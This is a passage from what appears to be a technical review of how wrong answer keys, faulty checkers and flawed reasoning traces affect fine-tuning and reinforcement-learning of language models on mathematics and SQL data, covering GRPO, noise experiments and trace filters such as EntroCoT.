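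Wrong keys let in more bad traces when the teacher gets several attempts at each question. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of matching the wrong key. With one attempt at each of the 500 affected questions, about 10 bad traces get through. If the teacher keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, up to sixteen times, about 138 do.

Even so, the harm to an SFT student should be small at this error rate. Those 138 traces would be about 1.4% of the final dataset. Chandra and colleagues found that training entirely on wrong-answer traces lowered a small model's score in competition mathematics by about 4 points, so 1.4% would lower it by less than a tenth of a point if the harm is proportional to the share of such traces. Losing 5% of the sound traces should matter little too, since Guha and colleagues could discard half their data at random with almost no effect. An experiment that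 changed only the keys, with the same questions and candidate traces, would test this estimate directly.

### How often keys and checkers are wrong

Measured error rates range from about 1% to more than half. *KisMATH* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) compared the answer keys for 1,000 problems from the GSM8K test set with answers from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and found 11 wrong keys and 9 ambiguous questions.

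In one problem, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The stored solution adds 4 and 1 to get 5 apples a day, which gives 150, but the right answer is 240. One of the ambiguous questions is about a man who has taken four holidays a year since he was 23 and is now 34. He has taken 44 or 48, depending on how one counts the years. This method misses a wrong key when o3 gives the same wrong answer, so the true error rate may be higher.

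Training sets compiled from many sources may be less reliable. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) manually inspected open-rs, a set of 7,000 mathematics problems, and reported an error rate of "15", presumably 15%. Some questions were labelled "Hard" but looked easy and had no worked solution, and almost all of these had wrong answer keys.

Selecting hard questions can concentrate wrong keys, because a question with a wrong key looks unsolvable. If a small model can solve 90% of the questions with right keys among the same 10,000, dropping every question it solves leaves 950 with right keys and nearly all of the 500 with wrong keys. The error rate rises from 5% to about 34%. Gao and colleagues' second difficulty filter drops questions that a stronger model never solves. This should remove most wrong keys, but also some sound questions that are very hard.

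A checker can also reject a correct answer when the key contains no mistake. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) read 20 randomly chosen answers that earlier researchers had labelled incorrect, and found that 8 were correct. The model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written the answers for problems in DeepScaleR, a mathematics training set. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases the checker did not recognise an equivalent form of the listed answer.

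They then re-examined the whole set in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem.
2. A program called math-verify compared the supposedly incorrect answers with those lists.
3. GPT-5 judged the answers that still appeared to be wrong, to catch differences of format.
4. The researchers read 100 of these judgements, added the errors they found to GPT-5's instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample.

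They found no errors in the final sample of 100, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. In total, they excluded 16.4% of the supposedly incorrect answers, leaving 12,769. Incomplete answer keys affected 9.0% of the original set.

The 16.4% is a share of rejected answers, comparable to the 17% in the worked example, and does not directly measure the share of wrong keys in DeepScaleR. It is also a rough figure. The process leaned towards exclusion, since it would also exclude an answer that matched one of GPT-5 Pro's own mistakes. On the other hand, if only 16.4% of the answers were correct, a random sample of 20 would have only about a 1% chance of containing eight or more correct ones. The hand check may have used a looser standard, or the pipeline may have missed some correct answers.

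Strict answer matching is still in use. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a rule for the MATH dataset that standardizes the notation and then compares the answers numerically only if both are plain numbers. Such a rule would reject 5.657 when the key is 4√2.

The highest error rate is in BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn plain-language questions into SQL database queries. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 600 items from its training set and had to correct 372 of them, or 62%. Questions about a database are often ambiguous, and a query can run without an error message and still return the wrong records.

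### Questions with no right answer

Some keys cannot be right because the question itself is broken. Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *MathDebugger*, built a benchmark to test whether language models can find such questions, along with errors in answers. They sort faulty questions into four classes:

- **Expression errors:** the wording is ungrammatical, ambiguous or cluttered with irrelevant information.
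- **Lack of conditions:** the question leaves out something needed to solve it, such as a figure.
- **Contradictions:** the stated conditions cannot all hold.
- **Unrealistic:** the mathematics works but the result makes no practical sense, such as a fractional number of people.

Annotators sort errors in the answers into three classes. A *logic error* is a wrong method or equation, a *computational error* is a mistake in carrying out a sound method, and an *expression error* is an incomplete or unclear statement of otherwise sound work. When an answer contains several errors, annotators label the earliest one that invalidates it.

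Liang and colleagues had models write faulty questions on purpose and kept 500 of each class, so these numbers don't measure how common each fault is in real data. The wrong answers came from models trying to solve sound problems. Of 610 wrong answers, 317 had logic errors, 232 had computational errors and 61 had expression errors.

Models were not very good at finding the faulty questions. Half of the questions were faulty, so guessing would give 50%, and the best of 14 models reached about 76% on both the easier and the harder problems. One geometry question contradicted itself by saying that an angle was either 30° or 45° when its other conditions already fixed the angle's size. OpenAI's o1 checked each step and found nothing wrong.

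The scores for finding wrong answers look better than they are because most of the answers were correct. On the easier problems, the best model scored 82.4%, but a model that approved all 800 answers would have scored 79.6%, since 637 were correct. On the harder problems, the best model scored 78.6%, well above the 62.8% that approving everything would give. The newest models tested date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

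Questions with missing information were the hardest to repair. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 94% of the unrealistic questions but only 52% of those that lacked a condition. Telling the model which class of error to look for raised the 52% to 56%. For filtering, dropping an underspecified question is simpler than guessing what its writer meant.

### How developers audit keys

One way to replace unreliable keys is to solve every problem again. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, did this for NuminaMath, a collection of 860,000 problems whose solutions were of uncertain quality. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct solved each problem using computational tools, and a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) rated the result. If the score was above a threshold, the new answer became the key.

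This dropped nearly half of the problems, probably including many of the hardest, and left 452,000. When people checked 100 of those, about 15% of the new keys were still wrong. Tang and colleagues also tried a majority vote among the original solution and two models' solutions, but it was less accurate.

Human review is more reliable but expensive. Annotating the 6,000 questions and answers in *MathDebugger* took two months and cost about $50,000, or roughly $8 per item. Much of that money went on labelling error types and writing justifications, so simply checking an answer key would cost less.

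A cheaper approach may be to review only the questions where a strong teacher disagrees with the key. In the worked example, with the teacher that is right 97% of the time, all 500 wrong keys are among the 785 discarded cases. Reviewing those cases at $8 each would cost about $6,300, compared with $80,000 for all 10,000 questions. In practice, the review would miss any wrong keys that the teacher matched. This is most likely when a similar model wrote the keys, because the two may share misconceptions.

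### When the key sets the reward

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes its own answers during training and a checker rewards those that match the key. A common algorithm for this is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The training code gives each one a reward *r*, usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and then calculates its *advantage*:

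$$A = \frac{r - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model answers the pens problem sixteen times. Twelve answers are 33, which is correct, two are 23 and two are 45. The table shows the advantage of each answer under three different keys:

| Answer key | Advantage of 33 | Advantage of 23 | Advantage of 45 |
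|---|---|---|---|
| 33 (right) | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 23 (wrong) | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 43 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 23 as the key, training strongly reinforces a mistake and discourages the right answer. With 43 as the key, no answer earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the question. (The formula divides zero by zero here, so the training code adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

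Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call these two kinds of wrong key *active* and *inactive*. An active wrong key is an answer the model sometimes gives, and an inactive one is an answer it never gives. A key can change from one kind to the other as the model learns.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions and replaced some of the answer keys with strings the model was unlikely to write. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% with 10% of the keys replaced, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%. Even wrong keys that don't teach the model wrong answers can therefore reduce the gains from training when the dataset is small.

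They also explain how a model can learn the right answer to a question whose key is wrong. Practice on questions with right keys improves its reasoning in general. Early in training, accuracy rose at a similar rate on both groups of questions, and only later did the questions with wrong keys fall behind. In their simplified analysis, the right answers keep gaining ground as long as the share of wrong keys stays below

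$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

Here *γ* measures how much an update on a question with a right key helps on one with a wrong key. *G_c* and *G_n* are the average sizes of the advantages on these two groups of questions. If *γ* were 0.5 and the two averages were equal, the limit would be one third.

### Zhu and Kang's challenge to claims of robustness

Several studies had suggested that RLVR hardly needs correct answer keys. According to Zhu and Kang, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained only on supposedly incorrect keys scored within 5 points on MATH-500 of one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang later re-examined those supposedly incorrect keys and found that about one in six was actually right.

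Zhu and Kang repeated the experiment with the 12,769 wrong keys that remained, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Compared with the same model trained on clean data, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. This suggests that much of the improvement others had seen with wrong keys came from learning the answer format.

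The wrong keys were the model's own mistakes, so they were active in Yang and colleagues' sense. The model matched them easily, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with clean data. Training made it more likely to repeat its habitual errors. When allowed several attempts at each test question, it solved fewer questions than before training, by up to 6.1 points.

Random keys did even more harm. Zhu and Kang replaced each key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. When every key is random, training rewards only accidental matches, and no correct keys are left to counteract those rewards. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that wrong keys merely waste data when the model rarely produces them as answers.

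The average loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, and it grew steadily with the share of wrong keys to 9.8 points at 100%. The 1.5-point loss is small enough to be luck if it comes from a single training run. These results suggest that a few per cent of wrong keys in a mathematics dataset would cause only a small loss, so "destructive" is too strong a word, although Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe.

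Zhu and Kang trained both models for 600 steps, which probably widened the gap. The model trained on wrong answer keys peaked at around step 200 and then got worse, while the one trained on clean data improved until about step 600. Stopping the first model early would have reduced the difference, but a developer would need a reliable test set to know when to stop.

### Random reward errors

Experiments that reverse some of the rewards at random also provide evidence for robustness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that in one experiment Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. It reached 75.9% without any reversals.

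Zhu and Kang object that real checkers don't err at random. A checker with a wrong key makes the same mistake every time, and a model can learn to exploit it. Random reversals mostly cancel out, as long as the checker is right more often than wrong. The review expresses this with a quantity *J*, which equals 1 minus the sum of the rates at which the checker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. In theory, the model learns more slowly as *J* falls towards 0 and gets worse when *J* is negative. This would answer the question in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) of whether learning collapses beyond some level of noise.

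Reversing 40% of rewards gives a *J* of 0.2, so the theory predicts much slower learning, but Qwen finished within 4 points of its score without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although *J* is then 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. These results are another reason to test models from more than one family.

How the errors are spread also matters. The review reports that reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups kept the best score within 2 points of a clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The GRPO formula suggests a reason. If all sixteen answers in a group are right, reversing every reward leaves them equal, so the model learns nothing from that question. Reversing just one gives a right answer an advantage of −3.87, which strongly trains the model against that answer.

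*The Art of Interrogation* (2026) reports that accuracy on spatial reasoning tasks fell steadily as more of the training labels were reversed at random, from 86.5% with clean labels to 84.1% with 10% reversed and 76.4% with 40% reversed. Rewarding the model for consistent answers, without using any labels, reached 83.8%, which was better than training on the labels once a fifth of them were wrong.

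### Correcting the keys or changing the algorithm

Zhu and Kang also tested naturally occurring errors. They trained five models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the 600 BIRD items, once with the original annotations and once with their own corrections. The corrections raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The test set was a separate part of BIRD in which others had already corrected 161 of 498 items, so errors in the test are unlikely to explain the result. With 498 questions, the smallest gain could be partly luck, but all five models improved.

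This is the strongest evidence that fixing answer keys can be worth the effort, since the errors were real and the models varied. Most of the items in the dataset needed correction, so the gain would probably be much smaller in a cleaner one.

Changing the training algorithm did not compensate for wrong answer keys. With half of the mathematics keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO. None improved on it by more than 2 points across all the tests, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below standard GRPO with clean data. One of them, PGFC, adjusts the rewards for a known error rate, but it failed even when they gave it the true rate. It assumes that errors occur at random, whereas a wrong key affects the same question every time.

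Yang and colleagues had more success by replacing suspect keys during training. Their method, Online Label Refinement, tracks the model's most common answer to each question. That answer replaces the key if it becomes more frequent during training and has ranked first most often so far. With half of the keys wrong and inactive, the method raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the same as with only 10% wrong.

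The method depends on the model's most common answer being right, so it can also reinforce the model's misconceptions. *DE-Venus* (2026), which tested the same method on the same model, reports that the method recovered little when 90% of the keys were wrong and active. The benefit also depends on how many keys are wrong. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with inactive wrong keys, the method raised the average by 5.7 points when 30% of the keys were wrong, but by 0.4 points when 10% were.

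## Errors inside the reasoning steps

An answer filter checks only the end of a trace, so an earlier mistake gets into the training data whenever the final answer still matches the key. Researchers study such mistakes either by planting errors in clean solutions, which lets them control exactly what is wrong, or by looking for bad reasoning in solutions that models wrote. Planted errors can severely damage a small student model's performance, but an answer filter would catch the most harmful ones. Among flaws that get past the filter, the largest measured loss comes from traces whose teacher model saw the answer before writing the reasoning.

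### Slips that stay put and errors that spread

A trace for the pens problem might contain "4 × 12 = 46" but continue from 48 and still reach the correct answer, 33. Or it might continue from 46 and end at 31.

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, compared local slips with errors that spread to later steps in long arithmetic. They wrote a program that adds, multiplies or finds a median one small operation at a time and prints the intermediate values, which gave them as many flawless traces as they needed. They imitated local slips by changing digits after the program had finished, and spreading errors by changing numbers while it was running, so that later steps used the wrong values. They then fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small model from 2023, on 20,000 traces at a time.

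Local slips did surprisingly little harm. The student learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every trace were wrong, and it learned nothing only when 90% were. Much of this is probably because the right digit remained the most common one at 70%. If a changed digit is equally likely to become any of the nine others, the right digit still appears 30% of the time at that level, and each wrong one about 8%. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common, so the traces no longer indicate which is right. The earlier experiment that randomised digits in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's training traces followed the same pattern.

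Errors that spread to later steps did far more damage. When the program changed more than half of the new numbers in each trace as it went along, the student failed at every task. It failed at finding medians, which involves harder sub-steps such as dividing by two, when more than 30% of them were changed.

Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a student can work around a local error by looking back at correct earlier steps, whereas everything after a spreading error is unreliable. The percentages are not directly comparable, because changing 30% of the numbers during the calculation makes far more than 30% of the finished text wrong and can also make the trace much longer. Part of the extra harm may come simply from the larger amount of wrong text.

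One recommendation is to remove traces whose errors carry into later steps and worry less about local slips. Keeping only traces with correct final answers already does roughly this, because errors that carry forward usually change the answer and local slips do not.

### Planting six kinds of error

Random digit changes don't look much like the mistakes that language models make. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) first collected real mistakes. They briefly trained OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, with reinforcement learning and gathered 601 of its wrong solutions to GSM8K's grade-school math problems. After reading 30 of them, they listed six error types, and two of the researchers then sorted the wrong solutions by hand. About 94% fitted at least one type.

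A program then inserted these errors into the correct solutions that come with GSM8K's training questions, altering one equation and recalculating everything that depended on it. One question asks how many students are in a class where two-thirds have brown eyes, half of the brown-eyed students have black hair, and six students have both. The correct solution is 6 × 2 = 12 students with brown eyes, then 12 × 3/2 = 18 students in total.

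| Error type | What the program does | Corrupted solution |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Gets the arithmetic wrong | 6 × 2 = 10.41722, then 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 |
| Hallucination | Replaces a number with a random one | 8 × 2 = 16, then 16 × 3/2 = 24 |
| Operator | Swaps an operation for its opposite | 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 |
| Operand | Uses a number from the wrong place | 6 × 2 = 12, then 2 × 3/2 = 3 |
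| Added step | Inserts a needless operation | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72, then 72 × 3/2 = 108 |
| Forgotten step | Leaves out an operation | 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3 = 36 |

The program planted each type of error in either the first equation or the last. Misra and colleagues also varied whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed. With the hallucinated 8, for example, the steps end at 24, and the final answer can be 24 (both wrong) or 18 (wrong reasoning, right answer). In the third combination, the steps correctly lead to 18 but the final answer is some other number. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the traces, in ten-point increments. Six error types, two locations, three combinations and ten corruption levels make 360 corrupted training sets, and a clean set brings the total to 361.

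OLMo-2-1B was trained separately on each set for four epochs, then tested on 1,319 questions with two attempts at each. A question counted as solved if either attempt was right. The model trained on clean solutions scored 43.61%. The average score for models trained on corrupted sets fell steadily as the share of corrupted traces rose, reaching 13.80% when every trace contained an error. The most harmful single set lowered the score by 43.57 points, to almost zero.

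Within that average, correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer did the most harm, traces with both parts wrong came next, and wrong reasoning followed by the right answer did the least. The order partly reflects how the test works, because it scores only the final answer and the first combination teaches the student to contradict its own work. A filter that checks answers against a correct key would remove the two more harmful combinations and keep the least harmful one, so much of the fall to 13.80% comes from traces that an ordinary pipeline would have discarded.

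Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last, as the work on spreading errors would suggest. All six types lowered accuracy, but hallucinated numbers did so more slowly than the rest. A likely reason is that a trace with a hallucinated number still applies the right operation and calculates the result correctly, so the student can learn the method and the arithmetic. The number is also different each time. Swapped operators train the student more consistently on the wrong method, since the traces multiply wherever the solution needs division.

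These losses are hard to reconcile with the finding by Chandra and colleagues that wrong-answer traces worked as well as right-answer ones on GSM8K. Their teacher model made its own mistakes, presumably on the steps that were hardest for it, and got most of the others right. The corrupting program inserts an error into any solution, however easy, and several of its errors follow rules that a student model can learn. GSM8K solutions also have only a few equations, so an error in the first can make most of the trace wrong. No experiment has yet compared planted and natural errors on the same questions.

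For the same reasons, the size of these losses is weak evidence of how flawed steps affect larger models trained on long traces. In long traces, the model often corrects its own mistakes, whereas a program that carries every error through to the end produces traces with no corrections.

### What reinforcement learning repaired

Misra and colleagues then trained all these students further with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described in the previous section, using the full GSM8K training set with correct answer keys. The student that started from clean solutions reached 60.71%, and the others nearly caught up. At every corruption ratio, the average was within half a point of the clean result, and the lowest single result was 1.83 points below it.

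Their explanation is that SFT teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. To test this, they replaced the GSM8K solutions with three-line traces that each add two numbers. The sums were correct in one version and nonsense in the other, such as 655 + 115 = 26. GRPO brought the student to 69.30% after SFT on just eight nonsense traces, compared with 35.00% without any SFT.

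Eight correct sums led to only 60.93%, more than 8 points below the result for wrong sums. It is hard to see why a model should learn more from wrong sums than from right ones, so the gap suggests that luck plays a large part in individual runs. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Misra and colleagues repeated the test with up to 256 short traces, and nearly all of these students beat all 361 students trained on GSM8K solutions. They suspect that longer SFT on detailed solutions narrows the range of approaches a model tries during reinforcement learning.

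Part of what the model learned from the short traces was probably how to format its answers, since the scoring program accepted only one exact format. With 32 attempts at each question, the model trained by GRPO alone solved 80.1%, and models trained from the other starting points solved less than 10 percentage points more. So the model could often find the right answer without any SFT, but did not reliably produce it in a format the scorer accepted.

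Misra and colleagues conclude that developers who plan to use reinforcement learning may not need to check every step of their SFT data. They point out that a student's accuracy after SFT was unrelated to its accuracy after GRPO. This adds little support for their conclusion, because the 361 students' accuracy after GRPO hardly differed, leaving almost no variation for their SFT accuracy to predict.

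A bigger difficulty is that clean solutions gave no lasting benefit either. If eight meaningless sums prepare a model better than thousands of correct solutions, filtering to keep those solutions clean would not help. This may be true only of easy problems. OLMo-2-1B could already solve 22% of the test questions in one attempt, so it would have started earning rewards quickly. On much harder problems, it might never earn a reward unless it first trained on good traces.

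### How often right answers rest on bad reasoning

Wrong reasoning with a right answer did the least harm of the planted combinations, but it is also the one that filtering by final answer leaves in the data, so it matters how common it is.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems. The final answer was right in 117 cases, and the reasoning was sound in 58 of those (49.6%). The reasoning was sound for 30 of the 52 right answers to problems from OpenMathReasoning, a public training dataset, and for none of the 13 right answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

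The graduate students applied the standard of a written proof, in which every step must follow from what came before. They failed any solution that assumed, without proof, that a pattern seen in a few cases always held, even if it did. Such a trace lacks a justification but may contain no false statement, and a model trained on it could still learn a useful way to search for answers. Probably well under half of the traces with right answers would actively mislead a model trained on them.

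*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes solutions that give an answer without calculation, rely on unjustified assumptions or apply a definition incorrectly. One solution reached the right answer even though it put ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 at about 3.318 instead of about 3.847.

The rates are lower in studies of other tasks. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers models that look up documents to answer questions. When its pipeline picked examples for preference training by their final answers alone, 19.8% of the preferred examples contained a faulty intermediate step. Picking them with a process reward model, which scores each step separately, cut this to 10.7%. In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office, travel and other everyday tasks and judged about 21% of the successes to be lucky, because the work behind them fell below a minimum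 standard. A small hand check by Chandra and colleagues found fundamental flaws in five of twenty right-answer traces, a rate between these and the earlier, higher ones.

Stronger teachers can also reach right answers through bad reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports bad reasoning behind 4 of 29 right answers by GPT-5 and 12 of 25 by o4-mini. The test used 32 questions on which a weaker model's right answers had all come from bad reasoning, so these rates are not typical. Both models are more than a year old, and newer teachers may do better.

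### Filtering by whether each part helps

Removing such traces requires a way to find them without a person reading every line. One trace in MetaMathQA, a widely used mathematics dataset, shows why this is difficult. In the problem, Jerry takes two 2-gram antacids that are 5% zinc and *x* 1-gram antacids that are 15% zinc, totaling 650 milligrams of zinc. The trace counts only one of the 2-gram antacids, which leads to 0.1 + 0.15*x* = 0.65 and *x* ≈ 3.67. It then rounds down to 3 on the grounds that nobody takes a fraction of an antacid. Counting both 2-gram antacids gives exactly 3, so the trace's final answer is correct despite the faulty reasoning.

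Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntroCoT*, present this example and a pipeline for removing others like it. The idea is that each part of a good trace should make the right answer easier to reach, so a part that makes it harder probably contains an error. The pipeline has four steps:

1. **Find the points of uncertainty.** At each token of the trace, DeepSeek-R1 assigns a probability *p*(*v*) to every token *v* that could come next. The pipeline measures how spread out these probabilities are by their entropy, $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$. This is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when it is evenly split between two tokens.
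2. **Cut the trace into five segments.** The cuts fall at points of high entropy, where the reasoning could have gone another way. Parts of the trace with more such points get more cuts, but the pipeline spaces the cuts out so that they don't bunch together.
3. **Test each opening.** A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, receives the question and the first segment and finishes the solution eight times. It does the same with the first two segments, the first three and the first four. The pipeline never shows it the fifth, which might give away the answer.
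4. **Keep or drop the trace.** If the share of right answers never falls as the segments accumulate, the trace stays in the dataset.

In the zinc example, the small model should do well until it reaches the claim that the larger antacids contribute 0.1 grams. It should then fail more often, and the pipeline would drop the trace.

The filter kept 344,000 of MetaMathQA's 395,000 traces and 480,000 of NuminaMath's 859,000. Li, Wang and colleagues trained two models on the full and filtered datasets. They also tried a version of the filter that cut the traces at random points. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

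| Student | Dataset | All traces (%) | Filter with random cuts (%) | Filter with high-entropy cuts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MetaMathQA | 25.94 | 24.62 | 28.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NuminaMath | 32.48 | 33.13 | 35.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MetaMathQA | 25.18 | 25.33 | 27.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 40.88 | 40.67 | 46.05 |

Student models trained on the filtered data scored higher in all four comparisons, by 2.3 to 5.2 points, although they trained on fewer examples for the same number of epochs. The largest gains were on AMC23, a test of only 40 questions. Without it, the gains shrink to between 1.3 and 3.6 points.

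The experiment had no control group trained on a random selection of the same size. The closest comparison is the version with random cuts, which kept roughly as many traces and made almost no difference on average. That rules out the smaller dataset as the cause of the gain. The result is a little puzzling, because even a filter with badly placed cuts should catch some errors. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that a random cut often puts an error and a later correct passage in the same segment, so the small model recovers and the filter misses the error.

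The filter also selects for things other than sound reasoning. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the small model's success rate, so the measured share can fall by chance. Treating the attempts as independent gives these odds of keeping a trace:

| True success rate after one, two, three and four segments | Chance that the filter keeps the trace |
|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 82% |
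| 50% throughout | 11% |
| 99% throughout | 79% |

The pipeline usually keeps traces that steadily help the small model, as intended. But it also keeps almost any trace for a question the small model can solve anyway, and it often drops sound traces for questions of medium difficulty. It sets aside questions that the small model never gets right, which would include most of those with wrong answer keys. NuminaMath has many unreliable keys, so some of its larger gain may come from removing those questions.

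People can misjudge steps too. Another trace has to find the day on which the most people can attend a meeting, and it counts how many cannot attend each day. Li, Wang and colleagues criticise it for counting absences, but choosing the day with the fewest absences is a valid method. The error is in the counts, which are wrong for three of the five days.

The method takes a lot of compute. It needs 32 completions per trace, or about 27 million for NuminaMath. The researchers ran these on 96 GPUs and used another 64 for the entropy calculations.

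For agents, some faulty steps are much easier to spot. In *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning*, Ferro and Lopez de Lacalle (2026) took attempts whose final replies a judge model had accepted, used a simple rule to delete malformed tool calls and repeated requests for the same information, and trained shopping assistants on the rest of each attempt. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70% for an 8-billion-parameter student but fell from 74% to 72% for a 70-billion-parameter one. People marked only about 200 replies per model, so either change could be due to chance. Both students learned to finish in fewer steps.

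In a larger test, Wu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 5,000 successful attempts, chosen either at random or for the highest process scores, which rate how the agent went about the task. The share of tasks solved at least once in three tries was 10 to 19 percentage points higher for models trained on the high-scoring attempts. This gain is much larger than EntroCoT's, but some of it may come from fewer wasted steps, because the scores also reward efficiency. The benchmark also counts an attempt as a pass only if its process score is high enough, so the filter selects for part of what the test measures.

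### Reasoning backwards from the answer

Another example in *EntroCoT* has a different problem: the final answer is correct but doesn't follow from the calculation. A dune buggy spends equal amounts of time at 60, 72 and 42 miles per hour, so its average speed is 58. The trace uses the wrong kind of average and gets about 55.2, but then gives its answer as 58. The writer, human or model, probably knew the answer beforehand.

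Developers often give a model the answer on purpose, a practice that goes back to STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022). When a model fails a question, STaR gives it the right answer as a hint and has it write reasoning that leads to that answer. The resulting trace passes the answer filter, so the data keeps questions that would otherwise drop out.

Such answer-conditioned traces caused the 16-point gap on MATH-500 that Lee and colleagues found in the experiment described in the first section. Qwen3-8B wrote both sets of traces and was also the student. The researchers used the same training settings for both sets, with one accepted trace per problem, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Training on traces written without the answer barely changed the student's original score of 95.2%, so the gap arose because the answer-conditioned traces made an already capable model worse.

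The damage depended on the kind of test:

| Test | Traces written without the answer (%) | Answer-conditioned traces (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, easiest level | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500, second-hardest level | 95.6 | 74.2 | 21.4 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |

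Scores fell most on hard problems that require a long derivation and did not clearly fall on multiple-choice questions. In programming, where every training example had passed its tests, answer-conditioned traces lowered the student's score by about 9 points.

Checking a trace for errors can't detect this flaw, because every step and the final answer can be correct. For example, a trace for the pens problem could begin "The answer should be 33", calculate that 48 − 15 = 33, and note that this confirms it. But a student facing a new problem doesn't have the answer to start from. On test questions, the students trained on such traces also wrote longer responses than the other students, and 7.4% of their responses contained no usable answer, compared with 0.4% for the others.

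To find out which traces did the harm, Lee and colleagues divided the answer-conditioned set by whether the answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning. With one seed, a student trained on the 438 traces that gave the answer early scored 64.2%, and one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. The researchers then deleted only the line where the answer first appeared in each of the 438 traces. This removed about 1.4% of a typical trace and raised the student's score to 88.8%.

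Dropping traces that state the answer early would therefore help somewhat, but it would also discard good data. When Qwen3-8B solved the same 438 problems without seeing the answer, it still stated the answer in the first fifth of its reasoning almost half the time, and a student trained on those traces scored 94.0%. Presumably these problems were easy enough to solve quickly, and the model spent the rest of the trace checking its work. An early answer seems to do harm only when the trace lacks the reasoning needed to reach it.

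Changing the instruction works better. When the model could still see the answer but was told to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the student's score rose from 78.9% to 90.7%. Two other instructions that did not ask the model to argue towards the answer raised it to 93.7% and 94.3%. So most of the harm comes from asking the model to justify the answer. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, found that traces written from the answer by a specially trained model taught programming better than the teacher's own reasoning, although this was a single training run by a developer promoting the method.

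The loss also varied by model, from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models, each trained on its own traces. Models that gave the answer much earlier in the trace when they could see it tended to lose the most (correlation 0.96). A developer can measure this shift on a few hundred traces before training.

Using hints only for questions the model failed, as STaR does, is less harmful. When Lee and colleagues added hinted solutions to Qwen3-8B's ordinary ones, so that 46% of the data was hinted, the student's score fell from 95.2% to 91.2%. With another model, it fell from 92.2% to 90.7%. The extra questions were presumably harder and may have offset some of the damage, but in both cases the student did better without the hinted solutions.

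## Overthinking: long traces on easy questions, needless branching and reasoning past the answer

A trace can be sound throughout and still be much longer than its question needs. This is usually called overthinking, a term that goes back to Chen, Xu and colleagues. Their 2025 paper *Do Not Think That Much for 2+3=?* described reasoning models that keep working on problems they have already solved.

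Deleting traces simply because they are long tends to produce a worse student model, but narrower cuts have done better. Dropping traces that keep switching approach has raised average accuracy by roughly 1 to 4 points. Deleting everything after the conclusion raised it by about 9 points in one small student model and by little or nothing in a larger one.

### What a long trace can contain

A token count treats very different traces alike. Here are four invented ones, each 8,000 tokens long:

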